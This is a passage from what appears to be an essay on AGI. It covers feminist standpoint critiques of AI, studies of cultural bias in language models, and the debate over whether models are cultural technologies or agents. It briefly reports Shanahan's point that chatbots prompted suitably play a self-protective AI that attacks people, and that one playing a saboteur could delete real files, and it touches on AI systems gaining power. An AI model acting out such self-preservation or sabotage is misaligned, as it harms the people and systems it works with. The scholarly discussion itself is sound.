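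Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of general intelligence. Such a system would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It would also learn useful tasks that people can't do, and researchers would measure it by how fast it learns. It would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, so dropping the word "general" makes little difference. LeCun's separate reason for not fearing it is that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. This is an objection to the premise about goals and would apply equally to a general system.

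Ecological rationality makes it harder to argue that intelligence leads to power. If success depends on how well a method fits its environment, high scores in mathematics or programming are weak evidence that a system could win a political struggle. During training, a program can check proofs or run code millions of times. Political struggles are rare, each differs from the last, and opponents change their behaviour once they see what the system is doing. Legg and Hutter noted that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

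Anyone who wants to know how dangerous a system is should therefore test it on tasks that resemble the feared ones, rather than rely on a single intelligence score. But the lack of precedents would also handicap the system's human opponents, who would never have faced such a system before. The outcome could depend on which side learned faster from the first few encounters.

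## Whose point of view does a general intelligence take?

To rank agents by intelligence, someone has to choose which environments count. Feminist philosophers have long asked who makes such choices and why other people accept the results as neutral. They write about knowledge more often than intelligence, but their argument reached AI research by the 1990s, and critics of AGI still rely on it.

### The god trick

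The best-known version comes from Haraway (1988), a historian of science who had trained as a biologist. She argued in *Situated Knowledges* that every observer sees from a particular position, with particular equipment. Dogs and cameras, for example, both pick up something real but miss a great deal. Her dogs had few colour-sensitive cells in their eyes but a superb sense of smell, so she and they learned different things from the same walk. A picture of Jupiter in a coffee-table book looks like the view from a spacecraft window, but engineers assembled it from digital signals and enhanced the colours.

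Haraway called the pretence of escaping the limits of one's own point of view "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She thought it came most easily to powerful groups, who treat their own position as the normal one. Her main complaint was that it lets people avoid responsibility, because when a claim seems to come from nowhere, nobody can ask the person who made it why they looked where they did.

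Haraway was just as hostile to relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other. Some scholars had argued that scientific facts are only moves in a struggle for power. She had been drawn to this argument, but found it gave feminists one more excuse not to learn modern physics. She also thought relativists played the god trick themselves, since they claim to occupy every position equally.

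Haraway argued instead that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". If someone admits that she sees from a particular position, others can check what she has missed and connect her view with their own. Haraway expected people with little power to be more alert to the god trick, but warned against romanticising them, because their views need criticism too.

Writers on AI often call the same fault "the view from nowhere", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who didn't mean it as an insult. In his 1986 book of that name, Nagel thought people become more objective by stepping back from their own view and forming a picture of the world that includes them and that view. He argued that this process could never be complete, because such a picture leaves out what an experience is like for the person who has it. Nagel and Haraway therefore agree that nobody reaches the view from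 nowhere, though Nagel still thought it worth moving toward.

The philosopher and standpoint theorist Sandra Harding explained how a whole profession can miss its own assumptions. Standpoint theorists start their research from women's experience, particularly of caring work, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Harding pointed out that repeating an experiment is a good way to remove values that differ between researchers, because their results will differ too. But repetition can't reveal a value they all share. If a profession excludes all women and all African Americans, its members may follow the scientific method carefully and never notice a sexist or racist assumption.

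Harding's remedy, "strong objectivity", requires researchers to study themselves as critically as they study their subject. She also advised them to start with questions that arise in the lives of marginalised people. For example, the sociologist Dorothy Smith asked why women do most of the work of looking after bodies and homes. Men who were free to spend their days on abstract ideas had tended to see this work as natural, so they hadn't thought to explain it. Harding said that the answers to such questions may lie outside the lives that prompted them.

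Her point about shared values applies to training a language model. If some raters like long answers and others like short ones, their preferences partly cancel out. But if all the raters share the same idea of what a polite answer sounds like, hiring more raters like them won't remove its influence on the model.

### Whose common sense?

Alison Adam, a computer scientist in Manchester, applied this critique to AI by examining a project called Cyc. Douglas Lenat founded Cyc in 1984 because expert systems, which applied written rules in a narrow field, had no common sense. A medical program might ask a man whether he was pregnant. Lenat's team tried to write down the millions of things that everybody supposedly knows, such as that if a person is in Manchester, so is her left foot. They hoped that by 1999 nobody would think of owning a computer without Cyc.

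Adam and Furnival (1995), in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, asked who "everybody" was. Cyc's builders marked some statements as the beliefs of a particular group, and Cyc treated unmarked statements as knowledge. When two economic theories conflicted, such as a Marxist and a capitalist one, Cyc treated one as knowledge and the other as a belief. The builders labelled the source of the unmarked statements "the world as the builders of Cyc believe it to be", written as a single word. Adam and Furnival thought this world reflected the views of middle-class professional men. They worried that Cyc could present prejudices about women or ethnic minorities as common sense.

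One of the unmarked statements was that an American driver is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) recounts Adam's reply, in her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, that a driver's chances may also depend on age, race, gender and type of car. The statement could be true on average and still mislead a young Black driver who relied on it.

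Adam found a similar problem in Soar, a program modelled on how people solve problems. Its makers had studied young male students at one American technical institute. In *Constructing Common Sense*, Sherron also criticised Cyc, arguing that such assumptions do most harm because neither builders nor users can see them.

These critics mostly examined how the systems were designed, so their work doesn't show how often Cyc gave bad answers. Much of what Cyc contained, like the fact about the left foot, is the same from any social position. Adam's argument is much stronger for statements about how people behave or should behave.

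A program's goal can also favour one point of view. Legal expert systems usually predicted whether a case would succeed. Adam proposed a system that would show a woman past cases similar to her own and let her decide whether to pursue hers. Both kinds of system could contain the same law, but Adam's design would give weight to the user's own judgement.

### Three claims about AI

Critics who apply these ideas to AGI tend to run three claims together:

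- The data and goals that people give an AI system carry somebody's standpoint.
- Claims that a system is neutral hide who makes the decisions.
- No system can be competent in every human situation.

A standpoint limits what a system can do only if it causes mistakes. A lack of competence is a limit by definition. But hidden decisions are mainly a problem of legitimacy, and would remain so even if the system worked perfectly.

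### Which people do language models resemble?

Keyes and Creel point out that developers no longer type in common sense by hand, but they do train models on convenient sources such as Wikipedia and large collections of web pages. These sources represent some people much better than others.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, family and trust. They compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 would mean that resemblance fell exactly in line with distance.

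The researchers also gave the model sets of three things and asked which two belonged together. Given a train, a bus and tracks, people in Western countries tend to pair the two vehicles, while people in many other places more often pair the train with its tracks. The model's choices were closer to the Western pattern.

The correlation is less informative than it sounds, because the measure of cultural distance also comes from World Values Survey answers. Once a model resembles Americans, some correlation of this kind is almost bound to follow. The model's resemblance to Americans is the more informative result. Neither test had right answers, so the results are evidence that the model had a standpoint, not that it was bad at anything.

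Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person from a particular country would. This brought the three newest models' answers closer to those of real people there for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. The models' standpoint was therefore partly a default that a user could change.

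Research from 2025 makes it less clear that models have a stable standpoint at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's apparent cultural values could shift with the format of the question. A model that agreed with a culture on some issues didn't reliably agree with it on others, and asking it to take a particular culture's view had erratic effects. If so, a model's survey score may depend as much on the survey's design as on the model.

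In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities, to see how well models speak for particular groups. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined the group would say than to what members actually said. One likely reason is that people rarely state their identity when they write online, so a phrase like "a blind person" is more common in text about blind people than in text by them. The models' answers were also less varied than people's. Better prompts reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

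Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Together, the studies support a modest version of the claim about standpoint. By default, the models lean towards the views of some populations, and users can shift them, but not reliably. This would make a model worse at tasks that depend on understanding neglected groups, such as giving them medical advice they will follow, but it is no reason to expect the model to be worse at mathematics or at finding security holes in software.

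### Who decides?

*I had nobody to turn to* (DeGuia et al., 2026) studied why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Several respondents thought chatbots had no bias towards any one human position. DeGuia and colleagues interpret this as the god trick, since a chatbot seems to draw on vast knowledge from no particular place while hiding the people and institutions behind it. They compare chatbots to Max Headroom, a 1980s television character presented as computer-generated, whom Haraway also used as an example.

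The respondents may have had a sensible reason for their trust. A chatbot won't gossip or throw anyone out of the house, and it may well be less prejudiced than the relatives a user could ask instead. But a chatbot can be safer to talk to and still have a point of view, and a user who assumes it has none may check its advice less carefully.

*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) recommends replacing the term "bias" with "positionality." "Bias" suggests that engineers could remove the fault and leave a neutral system, whereas "positionality" suggests that every output comes from some position, so people should ask which one and whether they are giving it too much credit. The new term works well for advice about how to live, but less well for plain errors. If a model recommends the wrong dose for women because its data came mostly from men, patients need the dose corrected, whichever term people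 use.

Defining AGI already involves hidden decisions about what matters, because the definition determines which tasks an AGI must master. A definition based on economically valuable work, for example, gives little weight to the unpaid care that Smith wrote about. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares definitions of AGI and finds that they rest on incompatible values, though they are often presented as purely technical. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) warns that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who seem to share a goal may want different things.

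*Abstracted Away* (2026) applies the same criticism to AI research communities, using the researchers' own experiences as evidence. It argues that when a field prizes neutrality and detachment, its habit of abstracting from people's lives goes unnoticed and so seems inevitable. Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender go further in their essay *The Myth of AGI*, telling readers to ask which social or political problems anyone promising or warning of AGI wants to paper over. That is a fair question about motives, but a self-serving warning can still be correct.

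Lucy Suchman, whose study of photocopier users helped to found research on situated cognition, later questioned whether "AI" is one thing. In *The Uncontroversial 'Thingness' of AI* (2023), she argued that even fierce controversies about AI strengthen the impression of a single object with powers of its own. She wanted critics to examine particular technologies, where they are used and what they do. Bender (2026) similarly argues that companies use one name to market game-playing programs, translation, face matching, chatbots and systems that supposedly recognise criminals from photographs, so the success of one lends credibility to the rest.

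One model can now do many jobs that used to need separate programs, so the shared name "AI" is less misleading than it once was. But a chatbot's skill at mathematics is still no reason to believe that software can identify criminals by their faces. People can follow Suchman's advice and still worry about AI's dangers, provided they say which system they mean, what it can access and who runs it.

### If nobody is neutral, what is wrong with bias?

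In 1993 the philosopher Louise Antony described a problem for feminist critics of science, which she called the bias paradox. These critics object that supposedly impartial research has a male bias. But if nobody can be impartial, bias can't be a fault in itself, and a critic who says that one bias is worse than another seems to need the impartial standard she has rejected.

Antony answered that people need biases to learn anything, and that biases are good or bad depending on whether they help people find the truth. The no-free-lunch theorems give her some support, since they imply that a learner needs a suitable inductive bias to beat chance. Finding out which of two learners makes fewer mistakes on the same problems does not require a view from nowhere.

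Harding responds to the charge of relativism in a similar way. She says that some social positions are better places to start than others because they lead to less distorted results. If one person says that women are biologically unfit to govern and a feminist denies it, they can't both be right, any more than two people who disagree about whether the earth is flat. Adam and Furnival are more open to the charge, since they wanted feminists to embrace relativism about knowledge without giving up their political commitments.

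This answer works best where evidence can settle the matter. Police records could show whether the rule about speeding tickets holds for different drivers. Evidence is less helpful in deciding how much a society should value equality compared with economic growth, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree. Harding thinks that democratic values have systematically produced less distorted beliefs, but that would not settle every dispute about values. When an AI system has to take a position on such questions, the only remaining issue may be who has the right to choose that position.

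### Could one system learn every perspective?

A defender of general AI can accept much of this and reply that a machine could learn many perspectives. It can read what nurses, prisoners and farmers have written in dozens of languages, which no single person could do.

Harding's theory supports this reply more than one might expect. She insists that people can learn to think from lives unlike their own. For example, Hegel analysed slavery without having been a slave, and men have produced feminist knowledge. Haraway allows that vision doesn't have to be organic, and hopes people will learn to see faithfully from another's point of view, even a machine's. Neither gives a reason why, in principle, a machine couldn't learn from many different people.

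Haraway distrusted the idea that perspectives can be added together into a complete one. She wrote that nobody can occupy all the positions of gender, race, nation and class at once. The difficulty is clearest when an AI system has to act. It could fairly describe both the landlord's and the tenant's side of a dispute over repairs, but if it has to decide who pays, it can't satisfy both. Knowing every perspective doesn't settle which one should prevail. Human judges have the same problem, but people can appeal their rulings or replace the judges.

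Feminist writers also distinguish a standpoint from membership of a group. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) explains that standpoint theorists think people achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on oppression and resisting it. Collecting more data about a group therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn what the group's most thoughtful members understand, though it may learn this from what those members write.

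Some knowledge will remain unavailable to AI systems because nobody recorded it, or because a community decided not to share it. Keyes and Creel note that people can have good reasons for keeping their data to themselves. So it is plausible that no system will be competent in every human situation, though no person is either. A system also doesn't need to understand everyone to gain power over them, just as colonial governments ruled for generations over people they badly misunderstood.

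Learning more perspectives could even make a system more dangerous to the people it learned from. When critics showed that facial recognition worked poorly for some groups, companies used the finding to justify collecting photos of more varied faces. The software could then recognise more people, and the companies still controlled it. Keyes and Creel conclude that better representation isn't enough while a few organisations control the data and the models.

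They suggest federated learning as a partial remedy. Ordinarily, a company gathers everyone's data in one place and trains a model on it. With federated learning, participants instead train copies of the model on their own data and send back only the changes to its adjustable numbers, which a central computer combines. One version trains related models for different tasks, so a community could have a model suited to its own needs without handing over its records. Someone still has to run the central computer and decide what the models are for.

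## Are language models minds, or a way to reach what people already know?

A language model trained on what nurses, prisoners and farmers have written might be a mind that learned from them or just a way of consulting them. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, takes the second view. In a passage from her essay *Stone Soup AI* that the programmer Willison (2025) posted on his blog, she called large models "cultural technologies" that, like writing, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia, let people use information others have created. She argued that people are wrong to see the models as individual agents like themselves.

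The essay's title refers to a folk tale in which travellers claim they can make soup from stones. The villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken, and the soup is rich. Gopnik retold the story at a 2026 event in Los Angeles that the John Templeton Foundation supported and described. In her version, the villagers are the people who wrote the training text, labelled data and rated the models' answers.

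Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, reserves the term "cultural technology" for technologies that change how people pass on knowledge, as printing did. In a looser sense, every technology is cultural, because people learn about it from one another.

### Passing knowledge on and finding things out

Gopnik bases her view on a contrast between imitation, learning what others already know, and innovation, discovering something new about the world. Children are good at both. A child who wonders whether a spoon floats can drop it in the bath, whereas a language model has only what people wrote about spoons and water, including their mistakes. The political scientist Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, explains that Gopnik and two colleagues therefore expect models to be poor at working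 out the structure of a new or changing world, and that they cite evidence that children do better than models at finding new causal relations.

Farrell, Gopnik, the statistician Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans developed the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that people can act on the world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies spread the results, but in their view these technologies would be useless if nobody had such abilities.

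Farrell and colleagues firmly classify language models as technologies. Part of their evidence is that models hallucinate, meaning that they make false statements as fluently as true ones. Farrell and colleagues attribute this to models having no conception of truth and falsity. But hallucinations could also come from training that rewards a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance, and people too sometimes invent memories without noticing.

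### Prices, statistics and language models

The *Science* paper also calls models social technologies, meaning that they organise relations among large numbers of people, as markets and bureaucracies do. It borrows an argument about prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop. The price of beans rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys fewer of them without hearing about the frost. The price leaves out almost everything about the harvest, but it is enough for her to decide how much to buy.

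Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call such a summary a coarse-graining. Gross domestic product, census categories and election results are other examples. All of them are lossy, so nobody can recover the details from the summary. The lost details can matter a great deal. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

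A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, and Shalizi explains how it loses detail. Most prompts never appeared in the training text, so the model has to rely on similar passages and treat some differences between them as unimportant. This lets it answer a new question sensibly, but it can also miss what was unusual about the question. Because training aims at good average performance, models tend to do worst in rare situations, often without any sign that something is wrong.

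Unlike a price, a model also lets people rework the material it summarises. Someone can ask it to rewrite a plain argument in flowery metaphors, or reduce ornate prose to a few plain sentences.

A coarse-graining can favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and could mix poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a better grade, then sell the mixture for more. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with such a technical-looking system. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have even more trouble challenging language models, since researchers often can't tell what a model's internal summaries leave out.

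The comparison explains a lot about how models fail, but it doesn't show that they aren't minds. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that no organism can grasp its environment in full detail. Macaques, for example, keep track of who would beat whom by exchanging signals of submission, which saves them from remembering every encounter. If macaques can be agents while relying on such coarse-grainings, so could a language model.

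### The job letter

According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application enters a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and Shalizi call this a mediated social relation, because a mechanism connects people who never meet. The market connects the café owner and the coffee farmers in the same way.

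Researchers with access to a model and its training text can sometimes use influence functions to estimate how much a particular document affected a particular output. If a programmer asks for a line of code to clean up some data, for example, much of the influence may come from answers people posted on the forum Stack Overflow.

Describing the exchange this way draws attention to people we overlook when we call a model an "agent". Farrell and colleagues point out that producers and distributors of information need each other, but each side gains when the other earns less. A few companies own the large models, so they may be able to keep most of the benefit.

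But a human careers adviser has also read hundreds of letters and learned from her colleagues. Her advice connects a client with earlier applicants too, and nobody concludes from this that she has no mind.

### What the authors concede

The cultural-technology thesis makes two claims, that people built language models out of human culture and that the models are not agents. Farrell and colleagues make the second claim only about large models. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't explore the world and find out what is true, since human brains do. In March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so, and that giving the current designs more data and computing power wouldn't change this.

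They also say that treating models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact". Print helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and markets and bureaucracies transformed societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They suggest that some cultural technologies, such as Wikipedia, may have more limited effects. Farrell and Shalizi think AI may be comparable to markets, bureaucracies and democracy. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that language models are only libraries and will change little.

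### Does human origin rule out agency?

Even if a language model's abilities come from culture, it doesn't follow that the model isn't an agent. Most of what people can do also comes from culture, as the cassava cooks show, and they are still agents. Shalizi tries to separate the two cases using the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with her, while intellect is the shared stock of methods, symbols and conventions that past intelligence has left behind. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it. Shalizi thinks language models offer stored intellect, not intelligence. But a person who has learned the alphabet has both, so we still need to know whether a model also has intelligence.

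Farrell once compared art made by language models to the movements of a planchette, the pointer on a Ouija board. Many hands push the planchette, but it has no will of its own. In *The proto-agency of LLMs*, Carrigan (2024) agreed that models are a by-product of collective agency, but doubted that they therefore have no agency of their own.

A better argument from origin is that if human writing explains everything a model produces, there is no need to suppose that the model believes or wants anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examined how far this explanation can go. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she means the poet. A photocopy of her page also refers to him, without the copier having to mean anything, because the copy has the right causal connection to what she wrote. This is true even if the copier ran by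 accident.

Lederman and Mahowald think the same explanation can cover most new sentences. A program that picked words at random from books would produce a sensible sentence only by luck. A language model does so reliably because it learned from intelligible text that people wrote. Its sentences can therefore inherit the meanings of their words, and the way they fit together, from human writing.

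New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so the reference probably doesn't come from earlier uses. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. On their view, the Marion Starlight example is evidence that language models have such states.

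A defender of Gopnik could reply that the reader supplies the reference when she recognises Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising answer, but object that a reader can also understand a meaningless "sentence" that the wind has blown into the sand. Their own argument persuades only people who think interpretationism might be true, and they stress that it doesn't imply that human-level AI is close. But it does show that the human origin of the text may not explain everything a model does with it.

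Other critics deny that models are agents, but their argument doesn't depend on where the text came from. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, compare a language model to a map, which doesn't know the way home, and an abacus, which isn't clever at arithmetic. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light on her wall in a repeating pattern can predict the next colour without knowing that there is a traffic light outside. They argue that people understand what causes such a pattern by drawing on their experience of acting and making a difference. This is a good objection to a system that only predicts, but a weaker one to a system that can act and see what happens.

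Farrell and Shalizi also argue from the origins of today's talk of superintelligence, which they trace to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* accepts their point that the texts behind these visions are decades older than language models. Good's argument is older still. But an argument's age doesn't show whether it is sound, and an old prediction about machines could come true through a technology its author never imagined.

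### When models are trained on results and given tools

Shalizi describes language models as systems designed to reproduce the patterns of their training text. This description fits the first stage of training well, but developers now also train models on tasks with checkable results. A model might attempt the same programming problem a hundred times while a program tests each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the steps that led to successful attempts more likely. People choose the problems and write the tests, and the model starts from what it learned from human text. But whether the code works doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it, so this training can reward a method that no one has used.

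In a footnote, Shalizi acknowledges that developers can "tilt" a model away from the patterns in its training text, and that they train on human ratings to do this. He thinks the possibilities for doing this are huge. Farrell and colleagues treat human ratings as another way models depend on people. That is reasonable for ratings, but less so for a test that a program runs.

Farrell and Shalizi come closest to answering this objection when they remark that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", even though optimisers adjust the models' parameters during training. A trained model just computes what to write next, without searching for the best available option as an optimiser would. But an agent doesn't have to be an optimiser. Herbert Simon, whose work is the basis of Farrell and Shalizi's essay, held that people usually settle for something good enough.

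Tools raise a further difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt their actions in response. By this definition, a system that edits a program, runs the tests and tries again when they fail is an agent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a design that looks even more like a person's reasoning, in which a system uses a language model to form a plan based on the system's beliefs and desires.

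Shalizi sets a higher standard, which requires an agent to have beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. He thinks that telling a model to "be an agent" merely makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of one. He adds that language models don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does. A thermostat compares the room temperature with its setting and acts on the difference. A system that keeps editing a program until the tests pass does something similar, although a model that writes one answer and stops does not. Once a harness runs a model's text as commands, text that an agent might have written has the same effects as an agent's actions.

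Shalizi could reply that the goal belongs to the user and the loop belongs to the harness. That may be true, but it only shows that the model isn't an agent by itself. His own story about Simon and Allen Newell makes the same point. In January 1956, they had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer hadn't arrived, so they gathered Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students and gave each of them a card with one part of the program. The group proved the theorems by following the cards. No one in the room had to understand the proof, just as no sailor on Hutchins's ship had to do all the navigation. If a group can reason this way, finding that a language model alone doesn't reason or plan wouldn't settle whether the whole system does.

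Farrell and Shalizi also cite research suggesting that models become "hot messes" the longer they reason, and that making them larger won't easily fix this. If so, AI agents will be unreliable on long tasks. They would still be agents, though, and OpenAI's Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games four months after the essay appeared.

The claim about what kind of thing a language model is is therefore most convincing for a model that only answers questions, and much less convincing for the systems that developers now build around such models.

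### What would change Gopnik's mind?

At the event in Los Angeles, someone asked Gopnik what would make her revise her view of current systems. She described a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought because of what it found. She said this would be more like "the kind of autonomous intelligence that a two-year-old has".

Astra explored and revised its approach in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games are small artificial worlds that people chose for it, and probably aren't what Gopnik means by the external world. A system that searches a company's software for the cause of a crash comes a little closer, because it discovers a fact about the world that may not appear in any text.

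Her test also leaves open how long a change of mind has to last. When a child discovers that spoons sink, she usually still knows it the next day. An AI agent can revise its plan during a task, but the model's adjustable numbers normally stay the same, so the agent keeps what it learned only if the harness saved it. Van Duijn and colleagues report that learning during use is becoming more important, and that a harness may also change an agent's behaviour through reinforcement. If such learning lasted and extended beyond a narrow task, it would be harder to say that the system was only passing on what people had told it.

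Gopnik names a test, which makes the claim about what kind of thing a language model is an empirical one. Evidence has much less bearing on the view of Goddu and colleagues, because they hold that a model is a tool and that even the best model can't become the thing it models. If a system passed Gopnik's test, they could still say that it was doing its users' tasks and had none of its own.

### Four ways to read the thesis

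Farrell distinguishes four ways of thinking about language models as cultural technologies, and deliberately doesn't say which is right. He is closest to "Gopnikism", Shalizi's name for Gopnik's position. On this view, culture is mainly a store of useful knowledge about the world, so a technology with no contact with the world can only pass that knowledge on.

Interactionists focus more on the people who read models' output. They follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who argued that ideas last when they suit the way human minds work. People are quick to detect agents, even in clouds and the wind, which may be one reason so many societies have believed in gods. The same habit could make them see a mind behind a chatbot's fluent sentences. This explains why people might be wrong to see a mind there, but it doesn't show that they are, since the habit evolved to detect agents that were often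 really there.

Interactionists also disagree about how easily models will mislead people. Some trust people's ability to spot false claims. Others worry that a model's errors are especially hard to spot, because they are predictions of what would normally come next and can be more believable than the truth, which is sometimes stranger.

Structuralists reject Gopnik's assumption that culture is valuable because of its connection to the world. In *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby argues that language is a system whose most important properties don't depend on what it describes or what speakers intend. A language model can therefore produce culture without intentions.

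The literary scholar Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, starts from a similar position but is more hopeful. He isn't sure that absolutely general intelligence exists, and he doesn't regard culture as a lesser substitute for it. He cites Christopher Manning's observation that humans aren't orders of magnitude more intelligent than bonobos, but that language made humans much more powerful. Writing then let people step back from language and build complicated things out of it, such as scientific papers. Underwood thinks models could let people do the same with styles, genres and habits of thought.

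Underwood gives a small example from the image generator Midjourney. A user chooses between pairs of pictures, and her choices produce a code for a style that may not have a name. She can then apply that style to other pictures as strongly or weakly as she likes. Underwood would like people to use similar tools to map ways of thinking, by comparing models trained on texts from different periods and cultures. He admits that someone could use the same tools to manipulate a whole culture.

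Underwood's use of Manning's observation supports the cultural accounts, but it also gives some reason for concern. If language made such a difference to a species not vastly cleverer than bonobos, a machine that is very good with language might gain a lot of power without being vastly cleverer than people. Underwood doubts that AI will simply take over important decisions, because he thinks these need independent legal persons who can argue and can't delete one another. He doesn't expect societies to grant that status to something anyone can copy and paste.

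The fourth reading comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who describe a chatbot as playing a role. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object at the start, but a language model doesn't have to. Each answer it gives rules out some objects, and at the end it names one that fits all its answers. On this reading, a conversation similarly narrows down which character the model is playing, and there is no true self behind the character.

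On this reading, models are made of culture but can still behave like agents, because human writing is full of characters who want things and make plans. One familiar character is the AI that attacks people to protect itself, and Shanahan and his co-authors say a chatbot will play that part if prompted suitably. Farrell reports that Shanahan expects the line between playing a role and really being an agent to blur as such systems act more directly in the world. For example, a chatbot playing a saboteur can delete real files if it can run commands, whether or not it wants to.

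## Can systems trained on human culture discover anything new?

If language models only pass on what people already know, they should do badly on problems that call for something nobody has written down. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested this prediction soon after ChatGPT appeared. They distinguished innovation from small extensions of what one already knows, as when someone who has reached a shelf with a two-foot ladder guesses that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation, in their sense, goes well beyond anything the learner has seen or heard, and they expected it to depend on contact with a changing world.

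### A compass, a ruler and a teapot

In one item of a test by Yiu and colleagues, a person has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is little help in drawing a circle. The right choice is the teapot, because it has a round bottom. Yiu and colleagues also asked which of the three objects goes best with a compass, for which the right answer is the ruler. They counted choosing the teapot as innovation and matching the ruler with the compass as imitation.

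The study tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The models received the questions as text, with the objects listed in all six possible orders because the order affected their answers.

| | Matching familiar objects | Choosing an unusual tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
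| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would pick the unusual tool a third of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did far worse, as one would expect from a system that follows associations between words. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months later, scored only nine percentage points below the children. The difference between the two OpenAI models was about seven times as large. The paper's full title ends with "(Yet)", and even in 2023 its results were as consistent with a quickly closing gap between models and children as with a lasting limit.

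A perfect score on the test also wouldn't prove that a model had gone beyond its training text, because a good enough reader could work out from ordinary facts about teapots that they have round bottoms. Yiu and colleagues accept that it is often hard to tell which process produced an answer. They concluded only that learning from large amounts of existing language may not be enough for tool innovation. Yiu went further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, saying that AI "is not an innovator" and that models can't change or improve on conventional wisdom as a young human can.

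### Experimenting on a hidden rule

The blicket detector, which Gopnik and David Sobel devised in 2000, is a better test because it lets the player experiment, which picking an object from a list does not. It is a machine that lights up or plays music when someone puts certain objects, called "blickets", on it. The player has to find out which objects are blickets. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, while under a conjunctive rule all the blickets have to be on it together. The experimenter decides which rule applies, so the player can't look it up.

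*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which early language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, couldn't work out the rule from observations. Later models reliably found disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Adults have the same trouble when they can only watch, and young children sometimes do better than adults.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, (2026) let players choose their own tests. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that knowledge of the earlier studies would help less. With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, so a player starts with 32 possible explanations.

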